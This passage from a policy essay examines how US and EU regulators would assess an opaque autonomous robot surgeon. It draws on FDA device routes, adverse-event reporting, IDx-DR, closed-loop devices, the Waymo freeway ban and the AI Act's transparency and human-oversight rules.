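Surgeons' ability to learn from explained failures could be a reason to prefer them even if the robot is better today. Suppose surgeons cure 80% of patients this year and improve by half a percentage point a year, while the robot stays at 90%. The surgeons catch up after 20 years. If hospitals have used only the robot, the total advantage after T years, in percentage points added up over the years, is

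10T − 0.25T²

With 10,000 patients a year, the robot's lead peaks at 10,000 extra cures in year 20. After that, the surgeons would have cured more people each year than the robot, and by year 40 the robot's lead would be gone.

The surgeons would have to cure 100% of patients in year 40 for this to happen. If their cure rate could not exceed 95%, they would need until year 45 to make up the loss, and with a limit of 90%, they would never make it up. Hospitals could also avoid the later losses by returning to human surgeons in year 20, provided that enough surgeons had kept operating for their cure rate to keep rising. This is a good reason to have human surgeons keep performing some operations.

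The result also depends on the robot not improving. If it improved by half a point a year as well, it would keep its ten-point lead until it approached 100%. If it improved by only a quarter of a point a year, the surgeons still wouldn't catch up until both reached 100% in year 40. Some of the surgeons' progress would presumably come from better scans and drugs, which would help the robot's patients too.

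So the argument works only if surgeons learn much faster than engineers can improve an opaque robot. Surgeons have an advantage when one explained case teaches a general lesson, such as that a nerve can look like a strand of scar tissue. But engineers can install a lesson in every robot at once, while a surgeon who doesn't hear about it may keep making the same mistake.

### How well the failures of marketed devices are recorded

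Learning across hospitals requires someone to collect reports of failures. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 devices that use AI. It found 943, and more than 98% concerned fewer than five devices. Most were about a blood glucose meter or a machine that identifies microbes.

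The reports often lack basic information, and more often than those on other devices do.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters because an AI system can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The reporting categories are also a problem. About 91% of the reports describe malfunctions, but a program that performs poorly on an unfamiliar group of patients may be working as designed. Only two reports are classified as deaths, and in both the reporter said the glucose meter did not contribute to the death.

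Babic and colleagues also point out that the database doesn't show how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. If reports of nerve injuries rose from 8 to 17 a month after an update, the robot might have become about twice as dangerous, or hospitals might have used it about twice as often. A company can also look worse than its competitors because it reports problems more conscientiously.

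Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that companies had recalled (corrected or withdrawn) 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in the American database and no safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. They had to match reports by device name, so they may have missed some filed under a different name. Still, a lack of reports about a robot does not show that it has no faults.

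*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined the same 903 devices and found published information on a clinical study for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with such a study and 7.8% of those without one. This gap is not strong evidence that testing prevents recalls, because the devices differ in many other ways. When Ren and colleagues accounted for some of these differences, the remaining link was uncertain.

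They found a clearer difference between kinds of device. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that are only software. A robot surgeon would belong to the first group. The most common problem recorded for recalled devices was that people had used them differently from how their makers expected. Engineers would not discover this by examining the software alone.

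A registry of robot operations could avoid most of these gaps. If every hospital recorded each operation, the software version, any takeover by a surgeon and the patient's later condition, researchers could calculate injury rates for each version. The robot could record much of this automatically, but someone would still have to check on the patients after surgery.

### Waymo's average and its failures on freeways

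Driverless cars show what a regulator may do when a machine has a good average record and a specific, repeated fault. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own figures, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), suggest its cars had about 185 crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

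On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and no car crashed there (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

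The restriction does not contradict the good average. Waymo only opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, so most of the miles behind the averages were probably on other roads. Cars rarely encounter closed construction areas, so a fault that appears only there would hardly affect the overall crash rate until it killed someone. The three cars also made the same mistake at the same site, which suggests a shared fault rather than bad luck.

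If the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the restriction will cause some crashes, because passengers will switch to cars with human drivers. But Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from entering construction areas, and they kept doing so. This is a weakness of fixing failures one at a time, since a correction can work in a replay of the last closure and still fail at the next, where the cones or the lighting are different.

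Before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that they can handle construction areas, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. In the meantime, it can test them on freeways with a trained specialist on board. As Paoletto describes them, these requirements concern how the cars perform and don't include explaining each decision. A hospital could similarly stop using Nora's robot on tumours close to the facial nerve, keep using it on others, and lift the restriction once the robot had spared the nerve in enough new tests, including some very unlike Nora's operation.

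## How the United States regulates medical systems that cannot be explained

The FDA would judge a robot surgeon mainly by its results, much as California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because of how they had driven there. To approve a high-risk device, the FDA needs "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. By law, the agency must weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Under FDA regulations, a device is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for, so a company can meet this standard without knowing why its device works.

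In Nora's hypothetical trial, the robot cured ten more patients in every 100 than human surgeons did, but it permanently paralysed the faces of two more. FDA reviewers would have to decide whether the extra cures outweigh the extra injuries, how certain both figures are, and whether a restriction, such as excluding tumours close to the nerve, would improve the balance. They could answer all these questions from trial results.

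An application for a high-risk device must include a full statement of its principles of operation. For a robot, this might be that a neural network trained on a certain set of recordings turns camera images into movements. Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* shows that the FDA requires a detailed technical description of the algorithms' inputs, outputs, main components and limitations for software that predicts a baby's delivery date from medical images. Engineers can describe a network this way even if they can't explain any of its answers.

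FDA officials don't all agree that this is enough. Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues* reports that officials in the agency's drug and biologics centres thought unexplainable models could be acceptable. The FDA's chief medical officer, Hilary Marston, was more concerned, because reviewers like to redo a company's analyses. Her objection is partly to secrecy, since reviewers can rerun an opaque model on the same data if the company gives it to them.

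### Three routes to market

The route a device takes depends mostly on how risky it is and whether anything similar is already on sale.

| Route | Usual kind of device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to an older device | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | General rules and some special ones for this kind of device are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective |
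| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence |

*Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a presentation by an FDA official, also lists an exemption for devices that treat conditions affecting fewer than about 8,000 Americans a year. The company must show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the device is effective. A robot for one very rare tumour could therefore go on sale with an uncertain cure rate.

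The FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), a notice for a public workshop, puts surgical robots in the moderate-risk class, which is reasonable for machines that copy a surgeon's hand movements. Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, and a moderate-risk device may then need premarket approval. A robot that decides where to cut would be an obvious candidate for reclassification.

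The choice of route would also affect every later robot. If the FDA authorized the first autonomous robot through De Novo, a competitor could seek clearance by arguing that its own robot was substantially equivalent. But two networks trained on different operations can have the same average results and fail on different patients, so similar averages would be weak evidence of equivalence. Premarket approval avoids this problem because each company has to show that its own robot is safe and effective. It also shields the maker from many lawsuits, which makes good evidence more important.

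None of these routes requires a device to be better than existing treatment. A robot that cured 80% of patients, the same as Hinton's human surgeon, could be approved if its risks were acceptable. FDA approval would therefore not confirm the 90% cure rate unless the company had asked to make that claim and submitted evidence for it.

A company can also test an unapproved device on patients if the FDA and an ethics board approve the study. This lets the company collect evidence, which a complete ban would prevent.

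### Where the law asks whether a doctor can check the reasons

Opacity does matter for clinical decision support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care as devices. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which Agler summarises:

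- It does not acquire or process medical images or signals from the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to independently review the basis for those recommendations.

The last condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software when they decide how to treat a patient. Suppose two programs recommend drugs for high blood pressure. One shows the doctor the published guideline it applied and the kidney test that ruled out the usual drug. The other is a neural network that takes in 400 facts from the patient's record and names a drug. The first program's seller may not need the FDA's permission, but the second's probably does. The second seller can still get permission with good evidence, even though its program is opaque.

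As a result, the FDA might never check the readable program, even if its guideline is out of date. Congress in effect relied on doctors to notice such mistakes, which they can do only if they have time to look and know enough to disagree. The exemption also gives companies a reason to attach explanations to opaque programs. A post-hoc explanation could make a doctor feel able to review a recommendation even when it doesn't describe the program's actual basis for it.

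The FDA's reading of the exemption has changed. In its final guidance of September 2022, the agency read it narrowly and counted software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or instruction, or advice for an urgent decision. For other software, it recommended telling professionals in plain language about the program's logic, data, validation and limits. A company could use machine learning and still try to meet this condition, because the FDA asked for an account of the method and its evidence, not for a model simple enough to follow by hand. Software that advises patients was outside the exemption. Cooley's *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) explains that the FDA referred developers of such software to separate policies under which it leaves low-risk products alone.

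In January 2026 the FDA relaxed part of this. Under the revised guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The condition about independent review remained, and a doctor with ten seconds to act can't review much, however clear the explanation. Agler's August 2026 presentation still gives time-critical use as an example of a use that makes software a device.

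Hinton's surgeon could not use the exemption, because it processes camera images and performs the operation itself. Even if it were fully interpretable, it would still be a device and would need evidence that it works.

### An eye test that makes the diagnosis itself

In April 2018, almost two years before Hinton's post, the FDA authorised an autonomous diagnostic system called IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The program checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. The program reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she should be tested again in 12 months.

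Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. A specialist centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared those grades with the program's results for the 819 patients who had both.

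| Specialist centre's grade | Program referred the patient | Program did not refer |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or none (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The researchers had set targets of 85% and 82.5% in advance, and the program exceeded both. With only 198 affected patients, though, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

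In its announcement, the FDA cited these results and listed patients who should not use the test, such as those who had received laser treatment for retinopathy. The agency did not require the program to explain each result to the patient or her doctor. However, IDx-DR is less opaque than Hinton's surgeon, because it combines the findings of separate detectors for signs that an eye specialist would recognise, such as small haemorrhages.

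The trial was good evidence of accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them went blind. That gap is easier to accept for a screening test than for an operation. The 65 people whom the program wrongly referred had an unnecessary appointment, and most of the 25 it missed would have another chance a year later. Nora would not get a second chance if a robot damaged her facial nerve. IDx-DR is therefore a good precedent for authorising an autonomous system on its results, but it gives little guidance on how strong those results should be for surgery.

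### Devices that adjust treatment by themselves

Some authorised devices also treat patients without waiting for a person. Agler's examples include insulin pumps that adjust their own doses and implanted heart devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms. In these closed-loop devices, a sensor measures something in the patient, a controller changes the treatment in response, and the sensor measures again. The FDA announced a workshop on such devices in *Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Devices; Public Workshop; Request for Comments* (2015). It issued final guidance in September 2023, which Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* covers.

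In 2016 the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that receives a sugar reading every five minutes and adjusts the patient's background dose. In the main trial, which had no comparison group, about 120 people with type 1 diabetes used it at home for three months, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Patients still had to enter their meals into the pump, and it stopped adjusting doses automatically if the readings looked unreliable.

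The FDA was more cautious about Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during examinations of the gut and cut the dose if their breathing or responses weakened. The agency refused approval in 2010, then granted it in 2013 on the condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Few hospitals bought the machine, partly because they still needed that professional, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2016.

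These devices are precedents for autonomy more than for opacity. An engineer can write down how an insulin pump turns a sugar reading into a dose. The pump uses only a few measurements, while a robot surgeon would respond to millions of pixels. The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices is still relevant to robots because it covers what happens when control passes between a machine and a person. For example, it advises manufacturers to provide a safe fallback for when a sensor fails and to test whether users notice the failure in time.

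Machine learning has begun to control some movements in the operating room too. Agler describes the Maestro system, which recognises surgical instruments on video and moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. The surgeon sees any mistake at once, as a bad view, and can correct it before anyone is hurt, a chance she would not have if a learned policy controlled the blade.

### Approving changes in advance

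Software can change after the FDA has reviewed it. SAGES (2025), a society of American gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, points out that regulators designed the device classes for products with fixed functions. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make certain later changes without a new application. The agency had already been approving such plans, the first as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

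The company must describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they could affect benefits and risks. For example, a robot's maker might plan to retrain the policy for a new camera model. It could commit to testing the new version on 500 recorded operations and on animal tissue, and to releasing it only if the robot avoided nerves at least as reliably as before. The FDA would approve the test and the pass mark before anyone knew the result.

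Such plans suit opaque systems because reviewers can judge a test without knowing how retraining will alter the network. But the test can miss problems. The 500 recordings might include no patient with an unusual nerve, and Yee and colleagues found with their appendix robot that a policy can get better at predicting recorded movements while getting worse at controlling a robot. A plan also can't give the device a new intended use, so the maker could not use one to move from parotid tumours to brain tumours.

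A device can perform worse without any update if the patients or equipment change. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes the agency as interested in "detecting changes in input and output". A hospital can watch for both kinds of change without knowing how the device works internally, for instance by comparing this month's images and injury rates with last year's.

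### What users should know

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They recommend giving users, and patients where relevant, appropriate information about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations when they need it. For example, a surgeon might read about a robot's trial before buying it, and see an on-screen warning about an unfamiliar tumour during an operation.

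The principles distinguish transparency from explainability. Transparency is how clearly a company communicates information, including the device's logic "when available". Explainability is how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic. Because the principles include the logic only "when available", the maker of an opaque robot could follow them by stating clearly that nobody can explain individual cuts and by publishing everything it knows about when the robot fails. The principles are not binding, so a company would not break the law just by ignoring them.

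### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The paper's web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy and doesn't settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

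It is unclear whether the paper's ideas would cover a robot surgeon, because a learned policy produces movements, which are not obviously "content", although the gallbladder robot's first network also writes instructions in English. But the paper is the FDA's fullest recent discussion of how to assess AI that acts by itself, and much of it would make sense for robot surgeons too.

The FDA suggests rating risk on two scales. One is the severity of the harm if the software is wrong. The other is how independently it acts, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four steps:

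- The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
- It directs someone to act.
- It acts under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts by itself.

Hinton's surgeon would be at the top of both scales. Making it explain itself would lower its rating on either scale only if the explanation helped a supervisor step in. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination of ratings would require, or how the two scales relate to the three existing device classes.

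The risk also depends on whether someone can check the output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to tell when it is wrong. The agency connects this with the independent-review condition for decision support. A patient under anaesthetic can't check anything, so the question for a robot would be what its supervising surgeon could check and how fast.

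*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a paper that mentions two studies calling generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for existing device rules. The studies recommend that regulators assess AI more as medical authorities assess doctors, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic retesting. They don't propose explanations as the remedy. The FDA is considering a version of this idea, which it calls competency-based evaluation, that would test the finished product as users will encounter it, not the underlying model alone.

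The evaluation would begin with benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as medical knowledge and safe behaviour. "Clinical confirmation" would come next, and the FDA lists several methods for it. A company might run the device on old patient records or carry out a full prospective study. It might also use shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. A robot surgeon could shadow a human one by marking where it would have cut. This would safely reveal some dangerous mistakes, but it couldn't establish a cure rate, because once the robot's choice differed from the surgeon's, nobody would know how the robot's operation would have ended.

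Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for testing that companies already do. She also criticises the paper for not discussing how a company should define what a device with varying outputs is supposed to do, although the pass marks depend on that definition. The comparison with doctors is also limited, because a robot that performs well under one lamp may not do so under another.

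Secrecy is a separate concern in the paper. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a company may build a device on another firm's general-purpose model without knowing how that firm trained, tested or updated it. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for its reviewers. These filings would reveal facts the developer already knows, but they would help less with complexity because, as the FDA notes in another paper, training datasets are often so large that even the developers can't know everything in them.

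The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Lenz, the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. For a robot surgeon, the trade might be reasonable for problems that appear within days, but not for cancers that take years to return.

### Robots with a surgeon in control, and robots without

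In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on them, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The draft covers robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to both.

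*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document on what companies should submit, including information on delays between the surgeon's movement and the robot's, the position of the instruments, software, cybersecurity and clinical data. Of the topics Kelly lists, labelling and training come closest to explanation, but they cover how to use the robot. This is understandable because the decisions come from a surgeon, who can be asked for her reasons.

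*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarises comments on the draft. Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, make the draft consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. Simulation would be particularly important for autonomous robots, because companies could simulate thousands of operations without risk to anyone. But simulators can overstate success, as Zbinden and colleagues' simulator did, so the FDA would need to know how well a simulator's failures match real ones before counting simulated successes as evidence.

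The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. On the event page, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), it invited manufacturers, health professionals, patients and others to share their experience and help it evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical questions and future policy among the topics. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems.

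The workshop's title shows that the FDA is starting from its usual question of whether benefits outweigh risks. Agler's presentation from four months earlier describes the possible risks in more detail. An autonomous machine may make an error before anyone can interrupt it, or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. People may trust it too much, reject its good advice, or lose track of what it is doing. Agler suggests reducing these risks by validating the algorithm and testing the machine on the bench, in animals, in patients and with users. She does not list opacity as a risk or explanation as a remedy, although a robot that showed its next cut could help with several of the problems she names.

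Her slides are an overview, not a policy, and the FDA may still ask for explanations when it writes rules for autonomous robots. As of early December 2026, it has no guidance written specifically for them. They are still regulated, and a company can already apply for premarket approval, but it would have to work out with the FDA's staff what evidence they would accept. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Medmarc says that another federal agency, ARPA-H, which funds health research, has offered up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

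### How much a clearance proves

The FDA's willingness to accept unexplained devices is easiest to defend if the agency has good evidence of their results. Critics have long argued that it often lacks this evidence. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route was not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. A defender can reply that a new scalpel or a slightly longer robot arm doesn't need a trial, and that requiring one would delay small improvements for little benefit.

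But small differences between devices can add up. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh and colleagues later traced its claim of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. The manufacturer recalled the implant in 2010, after about one in eight had needed replacing within five years. Unlike a neural network, the hip was not opaque. Engineers could examine every part of it, but it still failed because nobody had tested it properly in patients before it went on sale.

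The evidence for AI devices and surgical robots is also thin. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the study of 903 devices, found reports of clinical studies for 505 of them, only 12 of which were randomised. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data in the FDA records of fewer than half of the surgical robots they examined. Premarket approval is stricter but does not guarantee a large trial. In 2009, Sanket Dhruva and colleagues examined 78 approvals of high-risk heart and blood vessel devices. About two thirds rested on a single study, and only 27% of all the studies were randomised.

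For cancer surgery, the most serious gap is that the studies generally don't measure long-term results. RAPS's *FDA Urges Caution in Use of Robotic Surgical Devices for Cancer-Related Procedures* reported the FDA's February 2019 warning that it had not cleared or approved any surgical robot for preventing or treating cancer. Surgeons were using robots in cancer operations anyway. The FDA explained that it had generally judged the robots by complications in the first 30 days, but that it would expect longer-term results, such as recurrence or survival, for a cancer claim.

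The warning mentioned a trial published three months earlier, in which Pedro Ramirez and colleagues randomly assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to open or keyhole surgery. After four and a half years, 96.5% of the women in the open surgery group were alive and free of the disease, compared with 86% in the keyhole group. Surgeons used a robot for only about 16% of the keyhole operations, so the trial couldn't show whether robots caused the difference. But it showed that a widely used technique can lower the cure rate by ten percentage points without anyone noticing, even though surgeons could explain every step of it.

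The dispute continued in December 2025, when the FDA cleared a da Vinci robot for mastectomies that preserve the nipple. In a petition published by Northeastern University School of Law (2026), the petitioners ask the agency to withdraw that clearance or remove the procedure from it, restore warnings about robotic mastectomy that it took down in 2024, and state clearly that the use is unproven. The petitioners are arguing for one side. They object to missing evidence rather than opacity, since a surgeon controls the robot.

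An autonomous robot could raise the same problem even if the FDA put it in the high-risk class, depending largely on the use for which the company sought approval. If the company claimed that its robot cured 90% of patients with parotid cancer, reviewers would have to examine the evidence for that rate. If the company asked only for permission to remove parotid glands, it might try to rely on data about complications in the first month, and hospitals could then buy an approved robot surgeon whose cure rate nobody had measured.

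## How the European Union and the United Kingdom treat opaque medical systems

To sell the same robot in the European Union, a company would deal mainly with a notified body. This is an independent organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to certify devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. With the certificate, it can put the CE mark on the robot and sell it in every member state. The rules are in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021.

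The EU wrote these rules partly in response to a scandal. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body inspected the factory repeatedly without finding out, though testing the gel could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit them unannounced at least once every five years.

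### How the device regulation would assess a robot surgeon

The MDR divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Robots that copy a surgeon's hand movements are usually in class IIb. Class III includes treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how they treat the patient, such as closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators. A robot that finds the edge of a tumour and then decides where to cut fits this description well. For class IIb, the notified body can examine the documents for a representative sample of a company's similar devices, but for class III it examines the documents for every device.

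The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, in which it collects published studies and its own data, weighs the benefits against the risks and considers what other treatments are available. The benefit has to be measurable and matter to patients. For a class III device, the manufacturer normally has to run a study in patients, though the regulation doesn't require the study to be randomised or specify how many people it needs.

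Like American law, the MDR doesn't require a device to be better than existing treatment, but its risks have to be acceptable given the current state of medicine. A robot that cured 70% of patients when surgeons cure 80% would be hard to justify, unless it had some other advantage, such as working where there are no surgeons.

Opacity could make it harder for the manufacturer to avoid a study in patients at this stage. A company can sometimes skip the study by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on sale, but the comparison must cover the software algorithms, which is difficult with two neural networks that nobody can interpret. If the older robot belongs to a competitor, the company also needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical documents, and few competitors would sign one. A second opaque robot would therefore nearly always need its own study,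 whereas in the United States it might avoid one through 510(k) clearance.

The MDR does not mention artificial intelligence or require reasons for individual decisions. The closest it comes is requiring manufacturers to describe the device's principles of operation and mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". A strict notified body could use those words to ask hard questions, but the manufacturer could still answer with tests showing that the robot steers around nerves, without saying how the network recognises them. The software must also perform reliably and repeatably, and the instructions must describe the remaining risks and which patients the robot should not treat.

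After the robot goes on sale, the manufacturer has to keep collecting clinical data and update its safety report at least once a year. It must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or within ten if a patient dies. Known side effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified are exempt. Nora's paralysis might be exempt, because the trial had already found a 4% risk. However, the manufacturer must report any statistically significant rise in such side effects. If the rate went from 4% to 10% after an update, the authorities should hear about it even if nobody had reported any individual case or knew what had changed inside the network.

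### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats a robot surgeon as high-risk because it contains AI and needs a notified body's certificate. The manufacturer will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and test for accuracy. Two other duties relate more directly to opacity.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users, here the hospital and its surgeons, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions for use must cover its accuracy, when it may be dangerous, planned changes and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output only "where applicable".

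This can be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading relies on one of the Act's recitals, under which users should be able to understand how the AI works. Hinton's surgeon would seem to fail that test. On the looser reading, users need only enough transparency to use the system properly. The looser reading is more convincing, because a recital can't create a duty by itself and "where applicable" implies that some lawful systems won't be able to explain their output. A hospital can use a robot properly if it knows which tumours the robot handles badly, even if it can't learn why the robot made a particular cut.

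The word "output" fits a robot awkwardly. A radiologist can interpret a program's score before acting on it, but a robot's output is a movement, and the cut may be finished before anyone interprets it. If the robot displays its next cut first, the surgeon can interpret the plan before the robot carries it out.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

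- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware that they may trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

### A robot too fast to stop

Suppose a surgeon needs 0.8 seconds to notice that the robot is heading for the facial nerve and press the stop button. In that time the blade travels

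distance = speed × reaction time

At 10 mm a second, the instrument moves 8 mm in 0.8 seconds, which could easily take it through the nerve. The robot has a stop button, as Article 14 requires, but the button doesn't prevent the injury. The oversight has to be effective, so the button alone should not be enough.

The manufacturer could slow the blade to 1 mm a second near the nerve, so it travels only 0.8 mm before stopping. Cutting 10 cm at that speed takes 100 seconds instead of 10, a small delay in an operation that lasts hours. The robot could also pause before any cut it can't undo and show the surgeon the planned cut.

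Slowing the robot down doesn't always work, for instance when it has to close a bleeding artery quickly. A surgeon could instead set limits in advance, such as an area the robot may not enter. Article 14 allows oversight to vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, but it requires oversight during use, so limits set before the operation probably wouldn't be enough on their own.

It is also difficult to stop the robot in a safe state. If a surgeon stops it when it has cut halfway through an artery, the patient keeps bleeding. Somebody has to be ready to finish the operation, so a European hospital using such a robot would still need surgeons.

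### A robot that does worse with help

In an earlier example, a robot cured 90 of 100 patients by itself but only 89 with a supervisor, because she interrupted too many operations that were going well. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the robot. It doesn't require her to do so, but a surgeon who believes the robot is about to cut a nerve will step in.

An alarm could make her interventions more useful if she took over only when it sounded. Suppose it gives her time to save three of the ten patients the robot would have failed, but also sounds in five operations that were going well, and she cures four of those five patients herself. The result is 92 cures, two more than the robot would achieve alone. The instructions that Article 13 requires could then show surgeons how patients fared when someone took over with and without an alarm. Article 14's specific warning about trusting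 a machine too much does not cover this supervisor's problem, which was that she trusted the robot too little.

Every kind of supervision might lower the cure rate, however it is designed. If the rate fell by one percentage point, 100 more patients in every 10,000 would be left uncured. The manufacturer could then argue that a normal power to override is not "appropriate and proportionate", and that people should be able to stop the robot only in emergencies such as a fire. It would need to support that argument with a trial comparing the robot with and without a supervisor.

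Even such a trial might not settle the matter, because a supervisor is most valuable when something happens that the trial didn't include, such as a faulty update that makes every robot cut in the wrong place. It may be reasonable to lose one cure in 100 for protection against that, much as people buy insurance they expect to lose money on. But if the supervisor can't recognise the fault in time, patients lose those cures without being protected.

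### Which rules apply in December 2026

No medical device has to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. They were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, by the law firm DLA Piper, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, with amendments that included a delay to the high-risk rules. The amendments have since become law, and the new date for devices is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's summary gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include programs that decide which emergency patients to treat first.

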